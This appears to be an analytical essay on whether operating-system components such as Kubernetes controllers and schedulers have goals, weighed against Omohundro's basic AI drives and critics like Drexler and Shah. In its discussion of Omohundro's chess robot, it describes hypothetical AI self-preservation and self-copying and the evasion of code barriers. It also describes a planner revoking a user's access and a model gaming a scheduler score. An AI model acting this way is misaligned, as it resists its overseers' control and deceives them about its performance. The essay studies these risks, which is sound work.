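The claim that a system will resist shutdown is older than language models. Its best-known source is *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which the computer scientist Omohundro writes that a chess-playing robot built without special precautions will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

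Suppose a chess-playing robot plays ten games a day, wins six, and values every win equally, and its owner will switch it off tonight. If it plays as usual, it gets six more wins. If it spends the day copying itself to another machine and succeeds, the copy can win 2,184 games over the next 364 days. Copying is the better choice as long as it has more than about a 0.3% chance of success (6 ÷ 2,184). The robot doesn't act out of malice, and nobody gave it a goal of survival. It needs to survive to win at chess, as it would for most other goals. Omohundro wrote in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the logic and explain it to his friends.

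In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he applied the same reasoning to resources and to the goal itself. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. A system will also protect its goal from changes, because a future version with a different goal would stop pursuing the current one. Writers now use the term instrumental convergence for this pattern, in which very different final goals (the things a system pursues for their own sake) lead to the same intermediate goals.

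Omohundro expected AI of almost any design to become an optimizer, including systems whose goals start out vague or inconsistent. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay to travel in circles. An AI that can examine and rewrite itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies, and the more it removes, the more it behaves like a consistent maximizer. But it has that reason only if it cares about the losses they cause, so the argument assumes a system that already has preferences about the world.

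He also considered stopping self-improvement by putting "operating system barriers" around the AI's code. He thought an intelligent system would treat them as problems to solve and put all its effort into getting around them. He was just as doubtful about giving the AI a revulsion to changing its own code. The AI might build another program to do the computations it was averse to doing itself, or add a new layer of software on top of itself and modify that, which wouldn't trigger the revulsion because the original code would stay the same.

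*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, objects that a program's goal has meaning only within the options its makers defined. More computing power makes a chess program search deeper through chess moves, but it will never search for ways to defend its power supply, because doing so isn't a chess move. This is right about chess programs, which can beat you however you play but don't respond if you tip over the board. It doesn't carry over to systems with a wider range of outputs. A language model can produce any text, including commands for a computer, and in Veedrac's story such commands are how a question about paperclips leads to actions beyond answering it.

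In his abstract, Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", so he did not claim that they were unavoidable. Some goals work against them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

Drexler's more fundamental objection is that the argument covers only systems that act on final goals. He notes in AI Prospects that reasoning about a goal doesn't meet this condition. A model can explain why a chess robot would resist shutdown without itself resisting shutdown. He adds that training on rewards doesn't automatically give a system such a goal. Rewards adjust a system's parameters, so training can make it good at winning a game without giving it the goal of playing one.

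The robot fought for its existence because its goal was to win as many games as possible, a step that is hidden in the example. If its goal were only to win the current game, it would have no reason to copy itself for the sake of later games, and it would lose nothing by being off afterward. It would still have a reason to stay on until the game ended.

Critics answer that a goal doesn't have to be final to give an AI reasons to keep running and gather resources, so long as the goal lasts and the system acts on it. Building a power station takes years, whereas a chess game takes an hour, and during those years an AI pursuing the project has the same reasons as one that will pursue it forever. If Soares is right that long tasks need a persistent target, then giving AI such tasks creates the condition that Drexler says is missing. Drexler would leave the lasting goal with people and give each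 system only part of the work. The critics doubt that this arrangement will survive competition, because waiting for people is slow. The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that agents will outcompete tools for reasons of this kind.

### Where the two views part

Several disagreements run through this exchange, and ordinary software can help with most of them.

- What counts as a goal? By Soares's definition, the Kubernetes controller that replaces a lost copy already wants three copies, to a small degree. Drexler's objection concerns final goals that a system acts on. A stored description that software restores after every disturbance fits neither account neatly.
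- Does allocation need an objective? Order of arrival works without one, but thousands of services competing for computing power would put that simple rule under strain.
- Do targets stay bounded? "Win this game" gives a robot less reason to fight than "win as many games as possible". But a robot that wants to be as certain as possible that it has won can keep checking forever.
- Are fixed rules enough? Memory protection works because every access is either legal or illegal. Omohundro's AI gets around its revulsion to changing its own code by doing things that the revulsion doesn't cover.
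- What runs on the platform? An ordinary operating system would give Veedrac's script processor time like any other program. The kernel would have no interest in paperclips, and the script would pursue them anyway.

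## Whether a desired state is a goal, and which kinds of optimization matter

Soares and Drexler would probably disagree about whether a Kubernetes controller that keeps three copies of a program running has a goal. Some writers ask instead what kind of optimization a system performs. They think asking whether it optimizes at all is unhelpful, because under a loose enough definition everything does. Their definitions give different results for different parts of an operating system, and sometimes for the same controller.

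### Why everything maximizes something

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, showed how to describe any behavior at all as perfect maximization. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far, and let *a* be an action. Then define a utility function:

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

Under its own utility function U, the system earns one point at every step, and a system that behaved differently would earn less. Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches, which perfectly maximizes its own U, as do a kernel and a rock.

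The description is useless for prediction. U gives the point to whatever the twitching robot would do, so you can't write U down until you know, for example, whether the robot will resist when you reach for its off switch.

Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered the argument that a machine much smarter than people would look to us like a maximizer of expected utility, and that such maximizers are dangerous if their utility function is even slightly wrong. He agreed that the machine would look like a maximizer, but pointed out that everything does. He argued that the danger comes from particular utility functions, such as the number of paperclips in the world. If a function over histories wrongly gives a point to one in which Shah stubs his toe, the error leads only to a stubbed toe.

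Shah concluded only that a system's intelligence does not by itself show that it has goals. Even a twitching robot might contain an excellent model of the world that never affects its movements. He agreed that nobody would build such a robot, but then the argument that intelligent systems will have goals depends on what people choose to build. He made an exception for programs that store a utility function and maximize it. He would expect these to behave in a goal-directed way most of the time, because a stored function has to be fairly simple, and simple functions are especially likely to produce such behavior.

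### Whether a goal helps with prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a stricter standard, which he called the intentional stance. We may treat a system as having goals, he held, to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this into a number. An observer first names a possible goal. The method works out how something pursuing that goal would behave at each level of skill, assuming that its behavior is otherwise as random as possible, and keeps the level that best predicts the real system. The score is the improvement over random guessing:

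score = average log probability of the system's actions, given the goal − the same average for random guessing

In their example, a piece of cheese lies to a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes toward it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so would one that always went away from it, because the measure reflects how unlikely the behavior is to be an accident.

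Suppose a controller that counts copies finds two, three or four of them and can add one, remove one or do nothing. The goal "three copies" predicts its choice every time, so it gets a high score of log 3, or about 1.1. But the goal "block every illegal access" predicts a kernel's memory check equally well. In Dennett's terms, the goal is more useful for describing the controller, because the two words "three copies" cover its response to power failures, mistaken deletions and changes of mind, while the memory check's goal only restates its rule.

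The score also depends on which goals the observer considers. If the candidates include Shah's U, every system that follows a definite rule gets the maximum score. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that no objective measure is possible, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits the system. This is a good reason not to use a single score to certify that an AI has no goals. The observer's choice of goals matters less if people agree beforehand on a goal that worries them, such as staying switched on, and test for that.

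### Recovering from disturbances

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) sets aside goals and beliefs and looks at how a physical system changes over time. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states toward a smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it. If you change the guess while the program is running, the next adjustments correct it, and the program still arrives at the same answer. Most programs would crash or return something wrong. A team building a house also qualifies, because if you take down a wall overnight, they will put it back up. Bouncing billiard balls do not, since moving one changes where they all come to rest.

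The Kubernetes controller passes this test easily. The cluster ends up with three copies whether it starts with none, one or seven, even if you delete one along the way. Like all of Flint's examples, it has limits, and it won't recover if it loses every machine, or if it loses the controller and nothing replaces it. The controller also has what Flint calls retargetability, meaning that a tiny change gives it a new target. Changing a 3 to a 5 in the spec is enough, whereas no change that small will generally make a ball roll to the bottom of a different valley.

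Memory protection fails the test for the same reason a bottle cap does. A cap keeps water in a bottle, but if a drop gets out, nothing draws it back. The water only stays where it already was, so the set of target states is no smaller than the set of starting states. A kernel keeps programs out of each other's memory, but if a flaw lets one program read another's password, the memory check does nothing to remove the password from the program that read it.

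Flint describes optimizing systems as a narrower class than Drexler's AI services and a broader one than goal-directed agents. A program that recognizes faces is a service but not an optimizing system. A growing tree is an optimizing system, since it grows back after you cut off a branch, but it is not an agent. A robot with the goal of moving a ball somewhere is both an optimizing system and an agent. On this scale the controller is close to the tree, although nobody can separate the part of a tree that optimizes from the part it acts on.

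Engineers already run something like Flint's test on controllers. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022) presents a tool, Sieve, that disturbs a controller's view of the cluster in ways the controller should tolerate, then compares the outcome with an undisturbed run. Sieve found 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers, so even widely used controllers tolerate only some kinds of disturbance.

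### Searching and steering

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two activities that people call optimization. Selection compares many candidates and outputs one, like an algorithm that tries thousands of settings for a neural network and keeps the best. Trying a bad setting only uses computing time. Control steers along a single path, like a heat-seeking missile. The missile can't fly ten routes and keep the best, so each turn affects the outcome.

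Demski quotes and responds to a 2019 definition by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar things for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on its internal algorithm, not on what its behavior achieves.

The reconciliation controller fails this test because it never lists alternatives or scores them. *Anvil* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller that sets up ZooKeeper, a program that other distributed programs use to coordinate. The controller creates a network service, then a record of settings, then a record specifying three copies of ZooKeeper. At each step, its next request depends only on the desired state, the reply to its last request, and how far it has got in the sequence.

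A bug in one ZooKeeper controller shows what can happen without search. The controller checked whether the network service existed and, if it didn't, created both the service and the settings. If it crashed after creating only the service, it found the service on restart and skipped both steps, so the settings were never created, however often it ran. A planner trying to get ZooKeeper running could have looked for what was missing, but the controller had no way to find another route to its target.

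A system can therefore pass Flint's test and fail Hubinger's. Flint's definition concerns where the whole cluster ends up, while Hubinger's concerns how one program picks its next action. People did the searching beforehand, when they worked out which steps lead to a running cluster. The Kubernetes scheduler, however, does search in Hubinger's sense, because it scores the available machines and picks the best.

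Demski thought that excluding control left out too much. Plants, for instance, achieve complicated things in complicated environments without storing a target. A guided missile may have a simple model of the world and still calculate its turns from a formula. A chess program is a controller with a search inside it, since every move in the real game counts but the program considers many moves before making one. Demski wrote that using a search inside a controller is the best known way to build powerful controllers.

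Demski also explained why the difference matters for safety. A controller without search might steer powerfully toward the wrong thing and do severe damage, but not through an explicitly planned betrayal, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave. He warned that nobody understands such systems well enough to be confident about this.

### Adapting to changed effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its way of choosing actions (its policy) if those actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't an agent either, because if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep turning it on as the room got colder.

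A similar change would defeat a Kubernetes controller. Suppose each request to create a copy deleted one instead. If there were two copies and there should be three, the controller would request another, leaving only one. It would then request two more, and it would keep sending requests even after no copies were left.

If a thermostat's actions had different effects, the thermostat wouldn't adapt, but its engineers would notice and redesign it. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. In reinforcement learning, they likewise count the training process as an agent, because it would produce a different policy if actions had different effects. The trained policy generally isn't one, because it no longer changes. They conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever creates them.

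Checking each component of an AI service separately can therefore miss a target that the larger system pursues. A company might offer a model that pursues nothing between requests, but retrain it every month to increase sales. If a certain kind of answer stopped increasing sales, the next version would give a different kind. The company and its training process would then together meet the definition, with sales as the target, even if no single version of the model did.

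### Carrying out a policy and generating one

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, defines an agent by four parts: a goal, a memory, an interface to its environment, and a policy generator. A policy is a mapping from observations to actions, and an agent generates its policy while running, using its goal and what it has observed. A Kubernetes operator, which is a controller for a particular application, carries out a policy that a developer fixed before deployment, so Foster concludes that it is not an agent.

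Foster treats this as a continuum from fixed procedures, to policies with adjustable parameters, to planners, to open-ended generators. A traditional planner needs engineers to supply a model of what each action does. An agent built on a language model may have to work out what a tool does while using it, including whether its effects are reversible.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes close to the opposite conclusion. It defines agency as observable behavior that consistently steers outcomes toward specific targets despite obstacles, and the controller arguably behaves this way. Both definitions are consistent with the facts about the controller, but they differ on whether "agency" should describe a system's results or how the system produces them.

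The table applies the tests to three parts of ordinary systems.

| Test | Memory protection | Reconciliation controller | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it return to a small set of target states after a disturbance? | No, it cannot undo a forbidden read | Yes, within limits | Weakly: it places waiting work but does not restore a good arrangement later |
| Does it select or control? | Neither | It controls | It selects a machine for each piece of work |
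| Does it search internally, using a stored objective? | No | No | Yes, among the available machines |
| Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | No | Only together with its engineers | Only together with its engineers |
| Does naming a goal help predict it? | Barely | Yes | Yes, if the observer knows how it scores machines |
| Does it generate its own courses of action? | No | No | No, it only fills in the machine's name |

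### A requirement in the form of a target

Foster notes that people can inspect and test a fixed policy before anyone runs it, whereas with an agent they can examine only the generator. Sun and colleagues went further than testing and proved three Kubernetes controllers correct. They started from a requirement that they call eventually stable reconciliation. If the desired state stops changing, the actual state must eventually match it and then keep matching it. In symbols, for every description *d*:

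□( □desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d) )

Here desire(*d*) means that *d* is the current desired state, and match(*d*) means that the cluster matches *d*. The box □ means "now and at every later time", and the diamond ◇ means "now or at some later time". □desire(*d*) therefore means that the user never changes the request again, and ◇□match(*d*) means that from some moment on, the cluster always matches *d*. The outer box applies the requirement at every point in the run, so the controller must still meet it after an earlier success.

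Suppose a user asks for three copies and never changes the request. A controller that never reaches three violates the requirement, and so does one that reaches three and then drops to two permanently. If the user changes the number to five after an hour and leaves it there, the cluster has to settle at five. If the user keeps changing the number forever, the controller satisfies the requirement whatever it does.

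This is a liveness property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because any finite sequence of steps can be continued in a way that satisfies the requirement. However badly the first thousand steps go, the cluster may match the description at the next step and keep matching it. A cluster that has reached three copies and then lost one hasn't yet violated the requirement. Sun and colleagues write that reconciliation is "fundamentally not a safety property".

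The formula also nearly matches Flint's definition. The cluster may start in any state, but it has to reach the much smaller set of states that fit *d*, despite failures along the way. Kubernetes is ordinary infrastructure software, yet it is formally required to reach a target, so an AI modeled on it would have targets as well as rules.

However, both the target and the guarantee are modest. For ZooKeeper, "match" means that certain records exist in the cluster's data store and hold the right values, such as the number of copies. It doesn't require the service to be usable. The proof allows any number of crashes and failed requests but assumes that they eventually stop. It also assumes that other software eventually stops interfering. A built-in controller writes status reports to the same record that the ZooKeeper controller needs to update, and in the worst case it could always write first.

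Most controllers have no such proof. Sun and colleagues report that earlier testing tools had found 70 bugs, across 16 popular controllers, that kept the cluster from ever reaching the desired state. These made up 69% of all the bugs those tools found. *Garen* (2026) analyzes 51 consistency bugs in Kubernetes controllers and reports that many were still unresolved. Developers often rejected proposed fixes because the changes would slow the system down or break compatibility.

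### The system that does nothing

Lamport's observation that a stopped program can still be safe applies to whole platforms. A kernel that halts as soon as the machine starts will never let one program read another's memory, and an AI that ignores every request will never leak a secret. An idle system is useless, but it satisfies every invariant that holds at the start and that only its own actions could break.

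People want an operating system because it answers requests, gives each waiting program a turn on the processor, and, in a cluster, restores lost copies. These are liveness duties, and each requires the system to bring something about. Invariants appeal to people worried about AI because a rule such as "never read another program's memory" gives a system no reason to change anything, but invariants only limit how the system carries out the duties that make it useful.

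Deadlines complicate this slightly. Eventually stable reconciliation sets no time limit, so a controller that took a century to restore a web server would satisfy it. A user would rather require the server to be restored within five minutes. That requirement is formally a safety property, since there is a definite moment at which the controller has failed, yet an idle system would violate it. The argument therefore depends on the difference between prohibitions, which a system can obey by doing nothing, and duties, which require it to act. Deadlines also lead people to care about speed, which can easily lead to ranking faster results above slower ones, as schedulers do.

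Having a duty doesn't make a system dangerous. A kernel has a duty to answer a read request. It does so by following a fixed procedure, and the duty ends when it returns the data. Calling this duty a goal is harmless, but like Shah's U, the label does little to help us predict what the kernel will do next.

### Who writes the target, how wide it is, and how the system acts on it

A desired state is a goal in that the system works toward it and returns to it after setbacks. It differs in several ways from the goals that worry critics, beginning with who sets it. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a general theory of agency, uses this difference to separate machines from living things. An outside observer usually specifies a machine's goal in advance, while a living system generates its own goals, the most basic of which is to stay alive. By that standard, a Kubernetes controller has no goal of its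 own.

People control the number of copies only through the spec. If a user lowers the number there from three to two, the controller removes a copy, but if the user deletes a copy by hand, the controller replaces it, just as it would after a power failure. One advantage of the spec is that ordinary data can't rewrite it, so a sentence in a web server's log won't change a 3 to a 30. Foster points out that AI agents lack this separation. They interpret web pages and emails with the same machinery that they use for instructions, so a malicious page can redirect them.

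Targets also differ in how much of the world they cover. "Three copies of this program" covers a few records and the machines behind them, while "keep the online shop profitable" covers suppliers, customers, staff and the law. The wider the target, the more events count as disturbances to correct, and the more of those events are people's decisions.

Prediction can make even a narrow target dangerous. Suppose a controller's target is three copies, and a user keeps deleting copies by hand. The controller replaces each one because that is its only programmed response. A planner with the same target might predict that revoking the user's access would keep the number at three more reliably. The target doesn't rule this out, even though the user wrote it. To prevent it, designers would have to add a rule about access rights or make such actions unavailable to the planner.

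Behavior alone doesn't always show whether prediction is involved. Kubernetes lets users run its control software so that if a built-in controller fails, another part takes over its work. Engineers foresaw that failure and arranged the replacement. The controller did neither, though from outside the result looks like self-preservation. If the engineers replaced the controller's fixed steps with a language model that chose which steps to take, they could still specify the target, but they could no longer tell from the code how the system would respond to being turned off.

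## Where schedulers search for the best allocation

The Kubernetes scheduler compares machines to decide where a new copy of a program should run, while the controller that replaces lost copies doesn't compare alternatives. Optimization is easiest to find in the parts of an operating system that allocate resources, because engineers write the objective as a formula and change it when they dislike the results.

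### Filter, then score

The default Kubernetes scheduler handles each Pod in two stages. It first filters out the machines that cannot take the Pod, for example because they have too little free memory. It then scores the rest and assigns the Pod to the highest-scoring machine, choosing at random if several tie. A Pod that no machine can take stays in the queue.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 GiB of memory (a GiB is a little over a billion bytes). Machines A and B each have 8 processors and 16 GiB, and both pass the filter, but A is busier.

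| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| In use now | 4 processors, 4 GiB | 1 processor, 4 GiB |
| In use with the new job | 6 processors (75%), 8 GiB (50%) | 3 processors (37.5%), 8 GiB (50%) |
| Score by free share | (25 + 50) ÷ 2 = 37.5 | (62.5 + 50) ÷ 2 = 56.25 |
| Score by used share | (75 + 50) ÷ 2 = 62.5 | (37.5 + 50) ÷ 2 = 43.75 |

If the scheduler scores machines by the share that would remain free, B wins. This method spreads work out, which leaves every program some room for a sudden rise in load. Scoring by the share in use favors A instead, and packs work together so that whole machines stay empty and the owner can switch them off or save them for large jobs. Spreading is the default, according to DevOpsCube's *Kubernetes Bin Packing Strategies*.

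The job can run on either machine without violating any invariant. It fits on both, and the kernel on each will keep it out of other programs' memory. The two placements differ only in how well they meet the scheduler's objective, so even a complete list of invariants would not determine where the job should go.

Changing the objective takes very little work. Kubernetes' *Resource Bin Packing* describes a scoring method in which an administrator sets one score for an empty machine and another for a full one. Scores of 0 and 10 pack jobs together, and swapping them spreads jobs out. The administrator can also give each resource a weight. In the page's worked example, special hardware has a weight of 5, processors have 3 and memory has 1. One machine scores 5 and another scores 7, so the second gets the job. If the administrator raised the hardware's weight to 50, the first machine would win,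 because a larger share of its special hardware would be in use.

Other rules can also contribute scores. The scheduler combines the scores using weights that the administrator sets, as Kubernetes' *Scheduling Framework* explains. The result is an explicit objective function, which the scheduler computes for each machine it considers.

A designer could skip scoring and have the scheduler take the first machine that passes the filter. Hardly anyone would notice on a cluster with plenty of room, but on a crowded one, careless placement leaves capacity that nobody can use, and the owner has to buy more machines than the work requires.

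### Placing one job at a time

The Kubernetes scheduler is greedy: it makes the best choice for the current Pod without accounting for what might arrive next. Suppose two empty machines have 10 processors each, and two jobs arrive that need 5 each. Spreading puts one job on each machine. A third job that needs 10 processors then has to wait, because the 10 idle processors are split between the two machines. Packing would have put both small jobs on one machine and left the other free for the third job.

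Packing can fail as well. Suppose jobs needing 4, 5, 6 and 5 processors arrive, in that order, at the same two empty machines. A scheduler that packs puts the 4 and the first 5 together, which leaves 1 processor free on that machine. The 6 goes to the other machine and leaves 4 free there, so the last job doesn't fit on either. Putting the 4 with the 6 and the two 5s together would have fitted all four jobs exactly, but to find that arrangement the scheduler would have had to look at all four before placing the second.

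Kubernetes has started to move in this direction. Version 1.37 can queue a group of Pods as one item, according to Kubernetes' *Pod Priority and Preemption*, but the feature is still in beta and off by default. Considering more jobs together improves the search without changing what counts as a good placement. It also slows the scheduler, and the jobs people will submit later remain unknown.

### Whose work goes first

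When the cluster is full, someone's work has to wait, and scoring machines doesn't help decide whose. In Kubernetes, people set the order. An administrator defines priority classes, each with a whole number of up to one billion, and users assign their Pods to a class. Numbers above one billion are reserved for the system's own critical components. Pods with higher priority go first in the queue.

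A higher-priority Pod can also displace Pods that are already running, which is called preemption. If a Pod fits nowhere, the scheduler checks whether it would fit on each machine without any of that machine's lower-priority Pods. The scheduler generally prefers the machine where the Pods it would remove have the lowest priority, and it removes only as many as it needs to. Those Pods get 30 seconds by default to finish before the system kills them.

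Suppose a hospital gives its emergency-call software a priority of 1,000 and a research simulation 999. One copy of the emergency software can displace any number of simulations from a machine. A gap of one point has the same effect as a gap of a million because the scheduler compares only which number is higher. It would displace a simulation even if that lost a week of research and waiting would delay the emergency software by only ten minutes. If the hospital reversed the two numbers by mistake, the scheduler would displace the emergency software in the same way. Which work matters more is a value judgement, and the scheduler's only information about it is the numbers.

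This also means that anyone who can set priorities can take machines from other users. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a malicious user could create Pods at the highest priorities and push out everyone else's work. Administrators can prevent this with quotas that limit who may use the high-priority classes.

Preemption can override some limits that look like invariants. The owner of a program can set a "disruption budget", which limits how many of its copies may be down at once because of voluntary actions such as maintenance. During preemption, the scheduler first looks for Pods it can remove without breaking a budget. If it finds none, it removes lower-priority Pods anyway, so the budget acts as a preference that ranks below priority.

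Preemption is also the closest the scheduler comes to planning, since it predicts the result of removing Pods before it removes any. But it checks removals on only one machine at a time, so if the waiting Pod could run on machine A only after a Pod on machine B was removed, the scheduler won't find that solution.

### Searching a whole region

Kubernetes has a relatively modest optimizer. Large companies have built stronger ones, partly because a small percentage of their hardware is worth a lot of money. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. Borg packs jobs tightly and over-commits machines, promising programs more in total than a machine has, since programs rarely use everything they reserve. An owner may therefore relax even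 the rule against promising more than a machine has, for the sake of efficiency.

Borg also filters machines and then scores them. According to published notes on *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, spreading jobs across machines leaves room for spikes in use, while packing them tightly is bad for jobs whose load comes in bursts. Borg's scoring is designed to limit "stranded" resources, which are idle but unusable. For example, a machine with six free processors but no free memory can't take another job, so its free processors are stranded.

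Facebook, now Meta, went further and gave part of the problem to a mathematical solver. *RAS* (Newell, Skarlatos and colleagues, 2021) splits allocation into two levels. A solver assigns servers to "reservations", groups of servers for one part of the business, and recomputes the assignments every hour. A faster program then places individual jobs within each reservation in seconds. Previously, when a reservation ran out of room, it took a free server from a shared pool. That choice had to be quick, so it relied on simple rules, which made the overall assignment worse.

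The solver treats every possible assignment as a variable. Let x(s, r) be 1 if server *s* belongs to reservation *r*, and 0 otherwise. Each server can belong to at most one reservation. Leaving out some details, the solver chooses the values of x that minimize:

cost of moving servers + penalty for crowding a reservation into too few places + cost of spare servers

For every reservation, the choice must also satisfy this condition:

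total capacity − largest amount in any one power zone ≥ capacity requested

A power zone is a set of thousands of servers that share electrical equipment and can fail together. Newell and colleagues report that about one zone fails per month in each region. The condition guarantees that a reservation still has enough servers after losing the zone that holds the most of its servers.

Suppose a team requests 100 identical servers, and the reservation must survive the failure of any one zone. With two zones, it needs 100 servers in each, or 200 in total. With five zones, it needs 25 in each, or 125 in total, and with eleven, it needs 10 in each, or 110 in total. Spare servers are part of the cost the solver minimizes, so spreading the reservation out lowers that cost, and nobody has to write a rule requiring many zones.

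Newell and colleagues made a requirement a condition, or constraint, if it was important enough to justify denying a team servers, and otherwise included it in the objective to be minimized. But constraints sometimes conflict, for instance when too many servers have failed. RAS then softens them. It doesn't let any constraint become less satisfied than it already is, and it adds a large penalty to the objective for leaving one unmet. This is awkward for anyone who wants an AI platform to consist of invariants, because RAS, a real allocator, turns rules into objectives when resources are shortest.

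RAS assigns about 94% of servers to guaranteed work and keeps 2% in reserve for scattered failures and 4% for the loss of a zone. In one region with 36 zones, the reserve for losing a zone was 4.2%, close to the 4.06% minimum possible with that region's hardware and requests. A typical run takes about 30 minutes for a region with several hundred thousand servers. The solver can handle only about 10 million variables, so RAS first groups identical servers and ignores their racks, then refines part of the answer. A time limit can stop the search before it finds the best assignment, but Newell and colleagues calculated that 90% of the solutions were within 200 disruptive server moves of the best possible one.

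Assigning servers to reservations is one of dozens of problems that Meta handles with a general tool called Rebalancer. *Optimizing Resource Allocation in Hyperscale Datacenters* (Kumar, Mauri Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes each problem as assigning objects to bins, such as jobs to machines. A developer writes a few lines of code for each requirement, marking it as a constraint ("do not exceed a server's storage") or an objective ("balance processor use across servers"). The average problem has about seven requirements.

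Meta's largest problems have several million objects and 100,000 bins, which would mean about 100 billion yes-or-no variables. Rebalancer uses local search for these. It starts from the current assignment, finds the bins that contribute most to a bad score, tries moving objects in and out of them, and keeps the changes that help. This doesn't guarantee the best answer, but it is fast enough to reassign up to 700,000 servers among 6,000 reservations in under ten minutes. In another use, Rebalancer spreads up to 1.8 million pieces of databases and similar services across 27,000 servers within five minutes.

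Kumar and colleagues also rewrote Kubernetes' scheduling policies in about 500 lines for Rebalancer, which could then place a batch of Pods together. The rules for where Pods may go stayed much the same, but Rebalancer used a stronger search for the best way to satisfy them. How strongly a system optimizes is therefore largely separate from the rules it must obey.

### Scoring rules and schedulers written by AI

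People wrote the objectives in all these systems, and usually the scoring rules too. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, can search for scoring rules. It uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically, and builds on the best versions. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had found a rule for Borg and that it had been in use for over a year. By the company's own figures, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, equivalent to seven extra machines for every thousand.

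The rule is surprisingly short. For each machine, let *c* be the processors the job needs divided by the processors free, and let *m* be the same fraction for memory. Then:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The first two terms favor machines with plenty of room. The last two are smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so they favor machines where the job would use up processors and memory at the same rate. This helps avoid stranded resources.

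The rule again picks machine B for the job that needed 2 processors and 4 GiB. Machine A has 4 processors and 12 GiB free, so *c* is 0.5, *m* is 0.33 and the score is −3.00. Machine B has 7 processors and 12 GiB free, so *c* is 0.29, *m* is 0.33 and the score is −2.64. Spreading also picked B, but only because B was emptier. AlphaEvolve's rule picks B for that reason and because the job would take similar fractions of its free processors and memory.

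This rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't put a job on a machine without enough memory. Google's engineers could also read the one-line formula and test it in simulation before using it, which is partly why they preferred it to a neural network. AlphaEvolve searched a large space of possible programs to find the rule, but that search ended before the rule reached production, and only the rule now runs in Google's data centers.

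Other researchers have used language models to write whole schedulers. They rely on a Linux feature that lets developers load a new scheduler while the machine is running. Before loading the part that runs inside the kernel, Linux checks it for faults such as illegal memory access and endless loops. It can also remove a scheduler that leaves programs waiting too long.

*Towards Agentic OS* (2025) reports that in early attempts, simply asking a language model for a basic scheduler took 33 minutes and cost $6, and the result often made the machine slower. The paper proposes a system in which one stage infers from the running programs what the scheduler should optimize for, and another writes the code. In Kubernetes, an administrator would choose the weights, but here a language model chooses the objective as well as writing the code. If the model gets the owner's priorities wrong, better code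 will only make the scheduler more effective at pursuing the wrong objective.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) got much better results with *MorphSched*. The system first measures how a program performs under the standard Linux scheduler, then has a language model write a replacement, test it and revise it. They tried 120 combinations of machine, main program and competing background work. The generated schedulers improved the main measure every time, by 26.5% on average and by 87.3% at best. For example, when a Redis database shared its machine with a large software build, the 99th-percentile delay for its requests fell from 27 milliseconds to 7.

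The system wrote a separate scheduler for each combination and measured it on that same combination, so these gains don't show how well a scheduler would perform when the work changes. In some cases, the delay for the slowest requests improved but the average delay got worse. Hand-written schedulers also did better in some comparisons, including one in which Redis competed with a program that kept the processors busy.

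Zhang and colleagues' choice of score is the part of their work most useful for the question of goals. A scheduler, they write, "possesses no intrinsic performance metric of its own", since its value depends on the programs it serves. They started with the main program's speed, but found that this score could be gamed. A language model told only to reduce the main program's delays might write a scheduler that gives background programs almost no processor time, which would improve the score without breaking any rule about memory.

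They therefore added a requirement that background work keep a set share of its usual speed (85% in one Redis example). The system penalizes a scheduler for missing either requirement and accepts only those with no penalty. Among the accepted schedulers they checked, background work kept between 90% and 116% of its usual speed on average, depending on the main program. The fix worked because they knew what the first score had left out. People who write schedulers by hand rarely need to state that background programs should keep running, because they wouldn't think of stopping them, but a stronger search needs that requirement stated explicitly.

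### How far the search reaches

Defenders of the analogy can accept all this and reply that it doesn't support the critics' fears, because a scheduler searches only placements inside the cluster. It may consider ten million variables, but every answer is still a table that matches servers to reservations. The table has no entry for copying the scheduler to another company's machines or persuading the owner to buy more, so searching harder can only produce a better table.

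The reply is strong because how well a system searches is separate from which options it searches. Omohundro's chess robot became dangerous when its options included breaking into other machines. RAS optimizes far better than the Kubernetes scheduler but is no closer to having such an option. The scores are similarly limited to processors, memory, power zones and the penalty for moving servers, all of which the system can look up or calculate without predicting how anyone will react.

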